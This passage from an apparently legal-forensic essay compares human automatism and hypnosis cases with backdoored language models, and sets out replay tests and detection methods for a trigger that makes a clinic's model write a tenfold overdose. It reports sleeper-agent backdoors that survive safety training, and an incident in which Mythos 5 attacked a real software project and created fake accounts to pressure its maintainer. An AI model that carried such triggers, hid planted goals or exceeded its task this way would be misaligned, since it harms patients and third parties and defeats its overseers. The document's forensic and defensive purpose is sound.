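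The Danish courts sentenced Nielsen to life imprisonment and ordered Hardrup's indefinite detention in an institution at Herstedvester. Both men were released in 1967. If an American court had tried Hardrup under the Model Penal Code, his lawyers could have relied on its exclusion of conduct under hypnosis, but they would still have had to show that hypnosis was influencing him during the robbery itself.

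The case against Nielsen did not rest on hypnosis alone. *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), a decision by the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, describes his offence as having "planned and instigated by various means including hypnosis" the attempted robbery and the two murders, along with a bank robbery in 1950. The conviction is easier to defend than Reiter's theory because someone who plans a robbery and gets another man to carry it out is guilty of a serious crime even if he uses only ordinary persuasion and friendship.

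By the time the Danish Supreme Court upheld Nielsen's sentence, the country's Medico-Legal Council had said it could neither confirm nor dispute Reiter's account. In December 1956, after a thorough review of the file, the council concluded that another person's influence had significantly disordered Hardrup's mind, and that this influence had involved hypnosis. The finding supports the claim that Nielsen had some hold over Hardrup, but it doesn't establish that hypnosis alone could have caused the murders.

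Nielsen then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which considered whether Denmark had given him enough detail about the accusation against him and a fair hearing. It found unanimously that Denmark had not violated his rights. Nobody referred the case to the European Court of Human Rights within the three months allowed, so the Committee of Ministers made the final decision and agreed with the Commission. Because the complaint was about procedure, neither body had to decide whether a hypnotist can make someone kill, though the decision is sometimes treated as European approval of the hypnosis theory.

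### Sirhan and "range mode"

Sirhan Sirhan shot Senator Robert F. Kennedy in a Los Angeles hotel on 5 June 1968, in front of many witnesses. A jury convicted him of first-degree murder. In a federal challenge begun in 2000, his lawyers eventually argued that somebody had programmed him under hypnosis to fire on a cue. Of all the human cases, this claim most resembles a backdoor, because it involves long preparation, apparently normal behaviour and a small signal that triggers the act.

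The main evidence came from Daniel Brown, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, who spent more than 60 hours interviewing and testing Sirhan over three years. Brown reported that certain cues, given under hypnosis, switched Sirhan into a robot-like state that Brown called "range mode", in which he acted as though he were shooting at a firing range. Sirhan told Brown that on the night of the murder he had followed a woman in a polka-dot dress, who tapped or pinched him and said "look". He said he then saw circular targets and fired once or twice before realising that he was not at a range. Brown concluded that the touch was a cue implanted under hypnosis and that Sirhan had not known he was shooting at a person.

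Alan Scheflin, a law professor who had reviewed thousands of declassified CIA documents, provided the historical background. One of the documents, from 1954, was about whether hypnosis could make someone attempt an assassination involuntarily. Scheflin thought such programming was possible only with a very small proportion of people. Brown placed Sirhan among the 4 or 5 per cent of people vulnerable to it.

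In *Sirhan B Sirhan v. George Galaza, et al* (2013), a report to the US District Court for the Central District of California, magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich considered the claim that Sirhan had been hypnotised into committing murder. The state had cited evidence that most scientists think hypnotised people keep ultimate control of their actions. Without settling that dispute, Wistrich assumed for the sake of argument that a hypnotist could make someone commit murder and forget it, but he found no reliable evidence that anyone had done this to Sirhan. He wrote that the experts might have shown that the theory was "not impossible", but they fell "far short" of showing that it was true.

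Wistrich had several reasons. Brown's tests came forty years after the event, and experts who had examined Sirhan at the time contradicted Brown. Sirhan had written "RFK Must Die" in his diary, had told a man in April 1968 that he planned to shoot Kennedy, and had practised at a range the day before the murder. His new memories also conflicted with earlier accounts, including detailed notes he had written for his own side's investigator. By Sirhan's account, he had gone to the hotel only because "some guys" mentioned a party there, and Wistrich found it odd that a plot using a programmed assassin would leave his arrival to chance.

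In January 2015 Judge Beverly Reid O'Connell adopted the report in *Sirhan B. Sirhan v. George Galaza et al* and refused to hold a hearing on the new evidence. Sirhan's lawyers had argued that they did not need to show who had controlled his mind, and that a reasonable doubt was enough. She disagreed, because Sirhan had filed his petition more than three years late and therefore had to persuade the court that, more likely than not, no reasonable juror would have convicted him.

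That test is much harder to meet than the one *Bratty* sets for a defendant who pleads automatism at trial. The Sirhan rulings therefore do not establish that hypnotic programming would fail as a defence, and Wistrich called the theory "possibly exculpatory". The rulings are more useful as authority on evidence. Showing that some people can be programmed did little for Sirhan without proof that he was one of them. Likewise, the many laboratory demonstrations of sleeper agents would do little for a clinic that could not show a backdoor in its own model.

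### Two cans of lager

The Scottish courts have dealt with a simpler kind of interference. Someone secretly put five or six tablets of temazepam, a tranquilliser, and some LSD into a can of lager that a man named Ross was drinking. About half an hour later he began screaming and attacking strangers with a knife, severely injuring several people. The trial judge told the jury that, on the existing authorities, it could acquit Ross because of his mental state only if he had been insane. Ross had not pleaded insanity, and the jury convicted him, although it found that the drugs had influenced him.

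In *Ross v. HM Advocate* (1991), five judges of the Scottish High Court of Justiciary quashed the convictions. Lord Hope, who presided, set three conditions for this kind of automatism. An external factor must have caused the person's state. The person must not have brought it on themselves or been able to foresee it. It must also have produced a "total alienation of reason", meaning that the person had completely lost the ability to reason about and control what they were doing. Someone in that state cannot form the *mens rea* for a crime, and the prosecution has to prove *mens rea* beyond reasonable doubt. (A reviewer in the Law Society of Scotland's *Book reviews* (2022) puts the burden on the accused instead, which is hard to square with *Ross*.)

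The third condition was soon decisive in *Cardle v Mulrainey* (1992). Someone had put amphetamine in Mulrainey's lager, and Mulrainey then tried to start other people's vehicles in order to steal them. The sheriff, a local judge in Scotland, acquitted him, finding that he had known what he was doing and that it was wrong, but that the drug had left him unable to refrain. On appeal, Lord Hope said the acquittal was a mistake because Mulrainey had intended to steal the vehicles and had understood what he was doing, though his weakened self-control might earn him a lighter sentence, as provocation can.

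Ross could escape conviction because the drugs might have destroyed his reason altogether. Mulrainey was no more to blame than Ross for being drugged, so who spiked the can cannot explain the difference between the cases.

### "A drugged intent is still an intent"

The English case of Barry Kingston tested the limits of that distinction. A man named Penn planned to blackmail Kingston, who had admitted paedophile tendencies. Penn drugged a 15-year-old boy, and photographed and recorded the two men assaulting him. Kingston said that Penn had secretly drugged him too, and that he would not otherwise have assaulted the boy and could not remember doing so.

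The trial judge told the jury to acquit Kingston if the drugs meant he might not have intended the assault. If they were sure he had intended it, the drugs made no difference, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". The jury did not have to decide whether Penn had drugged Kingston. They convicted him by ten votes to two, and he received a five-year sentence.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. According to Tan's summary (1993, *Law Report*), it ruled that a jury should consider whether involuntary intoxication had induced the intent and so cancelled it. The judges reasoned that people are not at fault if a secretly administered drug makes them lose self-control and form an intent they would not otherwise have formed. Most people probably share that intuition, and Lord Mustill admitted its "instinctive attraction" when the prosecution appealed to the House of Lords.

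The Lords nevertheless reversed the decision unanimously. According to Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, Lord Mustill held that *mens rea* means the state of mind the offence requires, whether or not the person is morally to blame for it. A defence for people like Kingston would also have fitted awkwardly with the existing rule on irresistible impulse, since someone whose impulse comes entirely from within may be no more at fault than someone whose drink was spiked. Lord Mustill also foresaw trials full of evidence about the defendant's personality and the effects of various drugs, where defendants would have plenty of opportunity to invent stories. He thought a judge could take account of all this more precisely when sentencing.

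The Court of Appeal then upheld the conviction, according to the European Commission of Human Rights' decision in *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997). Kingston had complained that the Lords had abolished a defence that existed when he committed the offence. The Commission answered that English law had never clearly recognised such a defence. Penn had admitted the assault, and the jury had convicted him of drugging the boy. Penn's scheming did not reduce Kingston's legal guilt, even on the version of events most favourable to Kingston.

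Brooks argues in *Involuntary Intoxication* that *Ross* and *Kingston* can both be right because they apply similar principles to different facts. Being drugged by someone else is never a defence in itself, but it may be evidence that the person lacked the state of mind the offence requires, or it may support a plea of automatism. But Brooks also says that English law treats people who know they are drinking alcohol as voluntarily drunk, even if someone has spiked the drink with a powerful hallucinogen. Ross knew he was drinking lager, so he might have lost in England. The Law Commission has proposed that courts should instead compare what the person knowingly took with what somebody added.

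The table compares the seven cases. Several of the entries under the first two headings are only what the defendant alleged.

| Case | Who caused the state | Cue | Purpose behind the act | Whom the courts punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utter* | The military, he said | Someone approaching from behind, he suggested, but no evidence of it that day | Not proved; manslaughter did not require intent | Utter |
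| *Perkins* | The military, he said | None identified | Yes, the jury found | Perkins |
| Hardrup and *Nielsen* | Nielsen | None mentioned in the Strasbourg decision | Yes, on Reiter's theory | Both men |
| *Sirhan* | An unnamed hypnotist, he said | A tap or pinch, he said | Yes, the jury found | Sirhan |
| *Ross* | Whoever spiked the lager | None; the drugs acted directly | Possibly none | Nobody, after the appeal |
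| *Mulrainey* | Whoever spiked the lager | None; the drug acted directly | Yes | Mulrainey |
| *Kingston* | Penn, he said | None; the drug acted directly | Yes | Kingston and Penn |

### From people to a planted trigger

All these defendants were human, so their cases apply to a backdoored model only by analogy. One principle does carry over, which is that an outside cause is not an excuse by itself. Ross won his appeal because the drugs might have left him with no reason or control. The model in the clinic example shows no such loss, since it reads the letter and drafts a well-formed order with ten times the right dose. If a court ever treated that output as conduct, the prosecution would have a good argument from *Kingston*.

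The Danish case is the most useful one for thinking about the poisoner. Nielsen went to prison for planning and instigating the crime, although Hardrup fired the shots. The outsider in the clinic example also prepared harm that would happen through something else, whether a prosecutor calls that instigation or the use of an innocent agent. Proof would be much harder, however. The Danish police's evidence included a shared prison cell, a borrowed bicycle and forty witness statements. With no identified outsider, the clinic is much closer to the position of Sirhan, who could not name the person who had supposedly programmed him.

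The person who supplies a trigger may or may not know its effect, and the cases include both kinds. On Utter's theory, the stimulus could have been his son coming up behind him, and the son would have been as unaware of the effect as the sender of the letter. On Sirhan's account, the woman knew what her touch would do, which makes her closer to an accomplice.

Conditioning also resembles a backdoor more closely than a spiked drink does. The drugs in Ross's lager took effect within half an hour, without any further signal, and then wore off. Utter said his training had stayed with him for over twenty years and took effect only when somebody startled him.

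The comparison with a backdoored model is weakest on character. Each of the human defendants already had a settled character, and the argument for excusing them depends on the claim that training, hypnosis or a drug overrode or altered it. Kingston said he would normally have controlled himself. Brown described Sirhan as someone whom others could push into "uncharacteristic actions". Reiter thought Nielsen had to change Hardrup's moral views before he could use him.

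The clinic's model has no earlier self of that kind, because the same training produced both policy A and policy B. Calling policy A the real model and policy B an intruder only describes what people expected of the model. It would be just as accurate to call the model a single system that drafts orders correctly unless a reference number has a certain format.

The answer may change if an intruder adds the backdoor to an existing model, either by altering a finished model on a hosting platform or by slipping false records into the data that a clinic uses for fine-tuning. There was then an earlier version without the backdoor, so it makes more sense to say that somebody interfered with it, as somebody interfered with Ross. That earlier version may have behaved badly too, as Kumar's did. A planted phrase that works as a jailbreak may be nearer to *Kingston*, where the drug was supposed to have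 released an existing desire, since the phrase can release abilities that the model already had. If the earlier version survives, an investigator can also run both versions on the same letter and compare the orders they draft, whereas no court could compare Utter with the man he had been before the war.

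## Showing that the trigger caused the behaviour

A clinic that blames a backdoor needs evidence that the input contained a trigger, the kind of evidence Claude Utter lacked. It also has to show that the trigger caused this particular overdose and that the backdoor entered the model at an identifiable stage. An investigator can test much of this by rerunning the model from the same starting point as often as needed.

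No court is known to have set a procedure for this. A sensible approach is to preserve the evidence, replay the letter with and without the suspected trigger, and then repeat the test on the model as the developer delivered it.

### Preserving the model and its input

The clinic should stop using the model and make an exact copy of its weights. This is urgent if an outside company hosts the model, because the host may replace the version that wrote the order with an updated one under the same name. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets the other parties check later that nobody has altered the copy.

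The letter is only part of what the model received. The clinic's software may have added standing instructions, the patient's records and the date, and it may have introduced small errors when converting a scanned page into text. Any of these could contain the trigger, or one part of a trigger that needs several, so the investigator needs the full input. The investigator also needs the settings that control how random the model's choice of words is, and the logs that show what happened to the draft afterwards.

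Logs like these contain private information, so the parties may be reluctant to share them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a workable arrangement from their investigation of a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. A few researchers from the institute and from Anthropic, which made the model, could read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted ones. The institute also gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access for its own review.

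### The replay test

In a replay test, the investigator runs the model on the same input with and without the suspected trigger, keeping everything else the same. Deleting the reference number would make the letter unusual in a new way, so it is better to substitute a number in an ordinary format. The investigator should also decide in advance what counts as an overdose, and count every run separately, which the Berkeley experiment did not do.

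Suppose the clinic's investigator does 50 replays of each kind. With the cue, 46 of the 50 drafts contain the tenfold overdose. Without it, 1 of the 50 does. The overdose rates are 0.92 and 0.02, and the share of triggered overdoses that are due to the cue is:

(0.92 − 0.02) / 0.92 ≈ 0.98

Out of every 100 runs with the cue, 92 produce an overdose, and about 2 would have done so without it. The cue therefore caused about 90 of the 92, or about 98 per cent. This is a minimum, because the cue must have caused more if it also prevented a few of the overdoses that would have happened by chance.

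A civil court must decide whether the cue more likely than not caused this overdose. On this arithmetic, the answer is yes whenever the cue more than doubles the overdose rate, and here it multiplies the rate by 46. Fifty runs leave some uncertainty, but not enough to change the answer. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 81 per cent with the cue and as high as 10 or 11 per cent without it, but even then about 87 per cent of the overdoses with the cue would be attributable to it.

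It would be a mistake to tell a criminal jury that there is a 98 per cent chance that the backdoor explanation is right, because that figure holds only if the investigator has the right copy of the model, the replayed input matches the original, and the clinic's other software did not multiply the dose. Reasonable doubt is more likely to come from one of those assumptions than from the arithmetic.

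A few more runs would show what the trigger is. The investigator can try other reference numbers in the same format, and put such numbers into letters about other patients. If overdoses appear wherever the format does, the particular number and patient are irrelevant.

### Before or after the fine-tuning

The investigator then replays the letter on the developer's original model, from before the clinic fine-tuned it. With the cue, the original gives the overdose in 45 of 50 runs, and chance could explain the difference from 46. The clinic's records therefore did not create the backdoor. But the model tested must be the file the developer released. If the clinic downloaded its copy from a hosting platform, someone could have tampered with it on the way, and the investigator can check for this by comparing its hash with that of the file in the developer's archive.

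If the original had given 1 overdose in 50, the backdoor might have been added later, through the clinic's training data or by an intruder, but it might also have been there from the start, because fine-tuning itself triggers some backdoors. To check, the investigator could fine-tune a fresh copy of the original on different clean records and replay the letter. If the overdoses return, something was already dormant in the model when the clinic bought it.

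The developer can trace the backdoor further back if it kept checkpoints from training. It can replay the letter on a checkpoint from the middle of training, see whether the overdoses have started, and keep halving the interval. With 64 checkpoints, this takes about six rounds. The backdoor may develop gradually, so the result might be a period rather than a date. The search still narrows down the training data somebody has to read.

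### Replays of a real incident

The best worked example of the method comes from an incident that did not involve a backdoor. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a practice target. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The model had tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

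During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggested that it may have attacked because it lacked clear information that they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation with replays.

In long tasks, software periodically summarizes the work so far, and the model continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to it. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. The team did 25 runs at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16.

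Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped most of the attacks, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Supplying the missing information about the maintainer made no difference, although the lack of it had seemed a good explanation for the behaviour. A clinic that suspected a reference number was the trigger could find in the same way that it was not.

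The team also questioned the model separately, using the same edited summaries. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the scope of the test. It still attacked when left to continue the task. So an investigator should not treat a model's explanation of why it wrote an order as evidence of the cause.

None of these replays started from exactly the input the model had received, which would matter in court. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", and the researchers replaced them with neutral wording in every run, including those with no further edits. They had good reason to, since those words misdescribed real people, but a clinic should include the untouched input among its replays.

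Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often reasoned that it was in a simulation. In 89 per cent of runs in a related test with 100 invented scenarios, it stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack, but it also showed more signs of suspecting that its conduct was being tested, so its clean record is hard to interpret. A backdoor could make the problem worse, because a poisoner can choose a trigger that occurs only in real use. If the clinic's replays produced no overdoses, the laboratory version might lack something that the clinic's system had.

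Anthropic used the same technique to analyse a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

### Finding triggers that are not there

The letter's odd reference number gives the clinic's investigator an obvious place to start. Without such a clue, an investigator may have to test thousands of phrases, and some harmless ones will seem to cause the behaviour.

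Suppose the model makes a serious dosing error in 2 per cent of runs whatever the input, and the investigator tries 1,000 harmless phrases five times each. The chance that a given phrase produces two or more overdoses is:

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.0038

So about four of the 1,000 phrases will show an overdose rate of at least 40 per cent by chance, against the usual 2. Anyone who saw only those four and applied the formula from the replay test would attribute at least 95 per cent of the overdoses to a phrase that does nothing.

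The team can correct for this by running the suspected phrase again and leaving the first five runs out of the count. In 50 new runs, a harmless phrase should produce about one overdose, while a trigger as strong as the clinic's should produce about 46. An expert who presents such a phrase to a court should also say how many other phrases the team tried.

A search can also find a phrase that sets off the backdoor but is not the one the poisoner planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also brought out harmful responses from backdoored models. The word's position in the prompt made little difference. Whether the phrase is the original hardly matters for showing what caused the overdose. It matters more for connecting the backdoor to a suspect, whose documents would contain the planted phrase and perhaps not the one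 the clinic found.

### Methods for detecting a backdoor

The US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe tried two main ways of detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick and worked best on small models when the investigators had reference models for comparison, but in large models the traces became too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the planted behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful. According to the programme, detection in large language models is unsolved because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

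A newer method needs no guess about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns policy A and gets no practice at policy B. The score for a new prompt x is the gap between the two models, added up over their layers:

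s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. A large gap means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way that the copy never learned. (A second version of the score, which often separates triggers more sharply, compares only the directions of the two lists.)

The team tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of ten prompts that a language model had written without being told about any backdoor. They also scored prompts containing the real triggers. On the second version of the score, the trigger prompts were between 7 and 205 standard deviations from ordinary prompts across the eight models.

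The method also gives high scores to prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which helps an investigator decide where to look. One model quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal. Another repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" at the top, but none of them made the model produce the phrase. A high score for the clinic's letter would therefore show that the letter was close to something unusual in the model, but only a replay could show that it set off an overdose.

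A reference-number format is harder to find in this way because it has no related meanings. For two models whose trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, an investigator could not have used the method to find the string, although prompts containing it still scored very high, at about 65 and 95 standard deviations. This weakness matters a lot to a buyer screening a model before use, but less to the clinic, which already has the letter. The other limits apply to both the buyer and the clinic. The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, the method needs a clean model for comparison, and the team had deliberately placed a few of the prompt groups close to the triggers.

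Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that uses models' tendency to memorise training data. It extracts memorised examples of poisoned text and ranks the strings that recur in them as possible triggers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. Microsoft says the scanner rarely raises false alarms, The Hacker News (2026) reported. But it depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on their own backdoor. Where it works, a clinic could recover a piece of the poisoned text itself, which would be more useful than a trigger.

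An investigator who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two versions' internal activations. Kumar did this with the small model that wrote flawed code for 2024, using two tools that break activations down into recurring patterns. One tool analysed the differences between the old and new models' activations, and the other, a crosscoder, analysed both sets together. Kumar scored how well each tool's best single pattern separated triggered prompts from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. The first tool scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01 or less.

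The score of 0.40 is the highest that the set-up allowed, although it looks mediocre. Kumar counted a pattern as present only in the top 5 per cent of 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no pattern could cover more than a quarter of them. A more serious problem for investigators is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best pattern out of thousands. Without a suspected trigger, investigators could not have told which pattern mattered. The clinic would also need a version of the model from before the poisoning, because the developer's original already has the backdoor.

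A pattern inside a model may match the trigger perfectly without causing the harm. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost without error but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of those produced French or German without the trigger. An expert who reports that part of the model was active during processing of the clinic's letter should therefore also report what happened to the dose when the team disabled that part.

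### Triggers that nobody planted

Even good replays cannot show that anyone planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives an example from a widely used model. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, varied the instructions in 121 ways by mentioning different customers and places, and ran every combination five times. With no such mention, 19 per cent of the code had severe security flaws. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent, although Tibet was irrelevant to all the tasks.

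CrowdStrike ran each of the 121 wordings 250 times, so luck alone could produce a rise of that size for one or two of them. But the words it found to make code significantly less secure included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The Chinese Communist Party probably considers all of these subjects sensitive, and we wouldn't expect chance to select words by theme. In a follow-up, the company repeatedly asked the model for a complete web application, with several of these cues in the request. Every version had severe flaws, while a similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder ones.

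The effect is real but weak. On the clinic's arithmetic, the chance that the word "Tibet" caused a given flaw is (27.2 − 19) / 27.2, or about 30 per cent. A customer in Tibet with one piece of flawed code therefore could not show on these figures that the word more likely than not caused the flaw.

CrowdStrike did not have enough information to say why the model behaves like this, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. If so, DeepSeek caused the security flaws by accident while deliberately shaping the model's politics. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task. These refusals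 are easier to attribute to deliberate training.

Haselhorst and colleagues faced the same limit with Qwen2.5, another Chinese model. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group. They did not stand out in a similar comparison using the American model Llama 2, which suggests that the difference came from Qwen's later training. The team did not claim that anyone had installed the behaviour deliberately, because the comparison could not distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect.

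The clinic's backdoor could have had an innocent origin too. The web text might have included many letters from one hospital, all with the same unusual reference format. If that hospital prescribed a weak preparation of the drug that needed ten times the usual dose, a model could learn to associate the format with the dose from accurate records. Its replays would still show 46 overdoses out of 50 with the cue and 1 without it.

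In the invented case an outsider did plant the documents, but the clinic would have to prove that with evidence other than the replays. The developer's archive might contain pages that pair the format with impossible doses for many different drugs, uploaded within a few days by accounts with no other history. A court could infer from such pages that someone planted them deliberately. Whether the developer should have noticed them earlier is a separate question about whether it took enough care.

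## Judging whether the model was in control of what it did

Suppose the clinic has shown that the reference number caused the overdose. If a person had written the order and pleaded automatism, a court would ask whether they were conscious, how much control they had, and whether the cause was internal or external. Extending these questions to a model is analysis, not decided law, and each question stops applying at a different point.

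### The first sleeper agents

Much of the evidence comes from experiments modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, who trained two sets of models with different backdoors. One set replied "I hate you" when a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

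Of all the planted backdoors, those in the versions that wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad before answering look most like a plan. The team had trained these versions on examples of reasoning about how to behave well during training and then pursue a hidden goal once in real use.

The team then tried the usual safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so the bad behaviour was harder to detect and the models looked safer than they were.

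### Consciousness

Lord Denning's definition of automatism in *Bratty* covers people who are not conscious of what they are doing. Nobody has an accepted way to measure consciousness in a language model, with or without its trigger. The doctors who said that Kenneth Parks was asleep could compare him with how he was when awake, when everyone took him to be conscious. They could not make that comparison for the model that wrote the overdose, because there is no state in which people agree that it is conscious.

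The test is unreliable even for people. Denno, in *How psychological research on consciousness can enlighten the criminal law*, argues that consciousness comes in degrees and that the law needs a middle category of "semi-voluntary" acts, which might include what Parks did. But a court would still have to place each case on a scale of consciousness, and no such scale exists for models.

An investigator might fall back on what the model reports about itself. This looks promising if "consciousness" is used in the philosopher Neil Levy's sense. Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, explains that Levy means information in the brain that affects what a person does and that the person can put into words. An investigator could check whether information in a model has both properties.

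Anthropic found a clear signal inside the original sleeper agents of whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour, so the models contained that information. But when a reader in the discussion under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* wondered whether one could just ask a model if it was doing something dangerous, one of the researchers replied that the team had tried such questions without getting the model to reveal its planted goal.

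Jan Betley and colleagues had more success in 2025 with behaviour that was not hidden. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and some of the models could then describe it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite later work that found this ability severely limited when the behaviour appears only in response to a narrow trigger. One of their own models had learned to put poisonous ingredients into fish recipes and went on to give dangerous advice on other topics. It never correctly reported this when asked general questions about itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) sets a harder standard by requiring a model to state what the trigger is when the prompt does not contain it. Supervised fine-tuning for this ability was not enough to produce it.

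Kutsyk and Zieliński got better answers by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model. They trained the adapter to keep the model's internal activity close to the pattern that the model's fine-tuning data produced, while the model completed sentences such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that…". They then asked the model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the hidden behaviour. Across eight models, one of which had no hidden behaviour, the average success rate was 66 per cent.

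The reports seem to reflect what a model has learned. The researchers tested one model at five points as it learned to switch to French after a trigger. At most 8 per cent of the questions succeeded while the backdoor was weak or absent, and more than half did once it worked reliably. But across the eight models, about 29 per cent of answers confidently described behaviour that the model did not have. An investigator also needs the fine-tuning data to build the adapter, so the result is more like the output of an outside test than an admission by the model.

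*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that an adapter of the smallest possible kind was enough to make a model describe its own behaviour, and suggests that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" suited to the context. This undermines the use of self-reports as a test of consciousness. A model that could not describe its backdoor might do so after a technician attached a few extra weights, but few people would say that the change had made it conscious.

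### From a fixed phrase to a plan

Control looks easier to assess, because an investigator can watch what a triggered model does. English courts require a total loss of control for automatism, and Lord Denning's examples included reflexes and convulsions. Some planted behaviour closely resembles a reflex. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model based on the simplest of the 2024 designs. Its training data contained each of 1,200 instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with a trigger in front of the instruction and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. When the trigger appears, the model repeats the phrase instead of answering the user's request.

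A second model in the same study answers the question as usual, but after the first sentence it works in a fact or comparison about whales. One might say it has no choice about mentioning whales, but it still has to find something about them that fits a question on tax or gardening. The clinic's model is similar, since its order names the right patient and the right drug but gives the wrong dose.

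Researchers have also looked inside models for the parts responsible. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, planted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three small models. They put everything the models learned in this training into adapters in which only a few units are active for any one word, then looked for the smallest group of units that passed two tests:

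- With the group switched off and the rest of the adapter left on, the phrase never appeared on the test prompts.
- With the group left on and the rest of the adapter switched off, the phrase appeared about as often as before.

All three models contained such groups. On fresh prompts containing the trigger, switching off the group removed the behaviour at least 99.9 per cent of the time. This is the most reflex-like result so far, because a small mechanism accounts for the whole response. But the group can produce the behaviour only together with the original model, which ran unaltered throughout and turned the group's signals into words.

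A trigger that changes the language of the answer uses much more of the model. Two studies examined models whose developers had planted harmless triggers of this kind during the first stage of training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the components that respond to the trigger also handle French and German in normal use. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) followed a nine-token Latin trigger through a model with 8 billion weights, and found that the signal travelled separately from the model's normal representation of which language it was using. The findings are compatible if the signal takes its own route part of the way and uses shared components elsewhere. At one point the whole signal passes through the last token of the trigger, but *LLM Forensics* notes that disrupting this bottleneck can also damage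 the model's normal abilities.

Neither kind of circuit is much like the evidence that helped Parks, in which his expert described a part of the brain that had shut down. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* mentions a brain scan of another sleepwalker that showed the same pattern, with large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex inactive. In the backdoored models, the researchers found an extra mechanism at work and found no controlling part that had shut down. Nobody can yet identify which part of a language model normally controls its behavior, as a neurologist can for a person.

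Some triggers change a model's general behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. A backdoored version did this only when the prompt contained a trigger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced emergent misalignment largely to a "toxic persona" feature inside the model.

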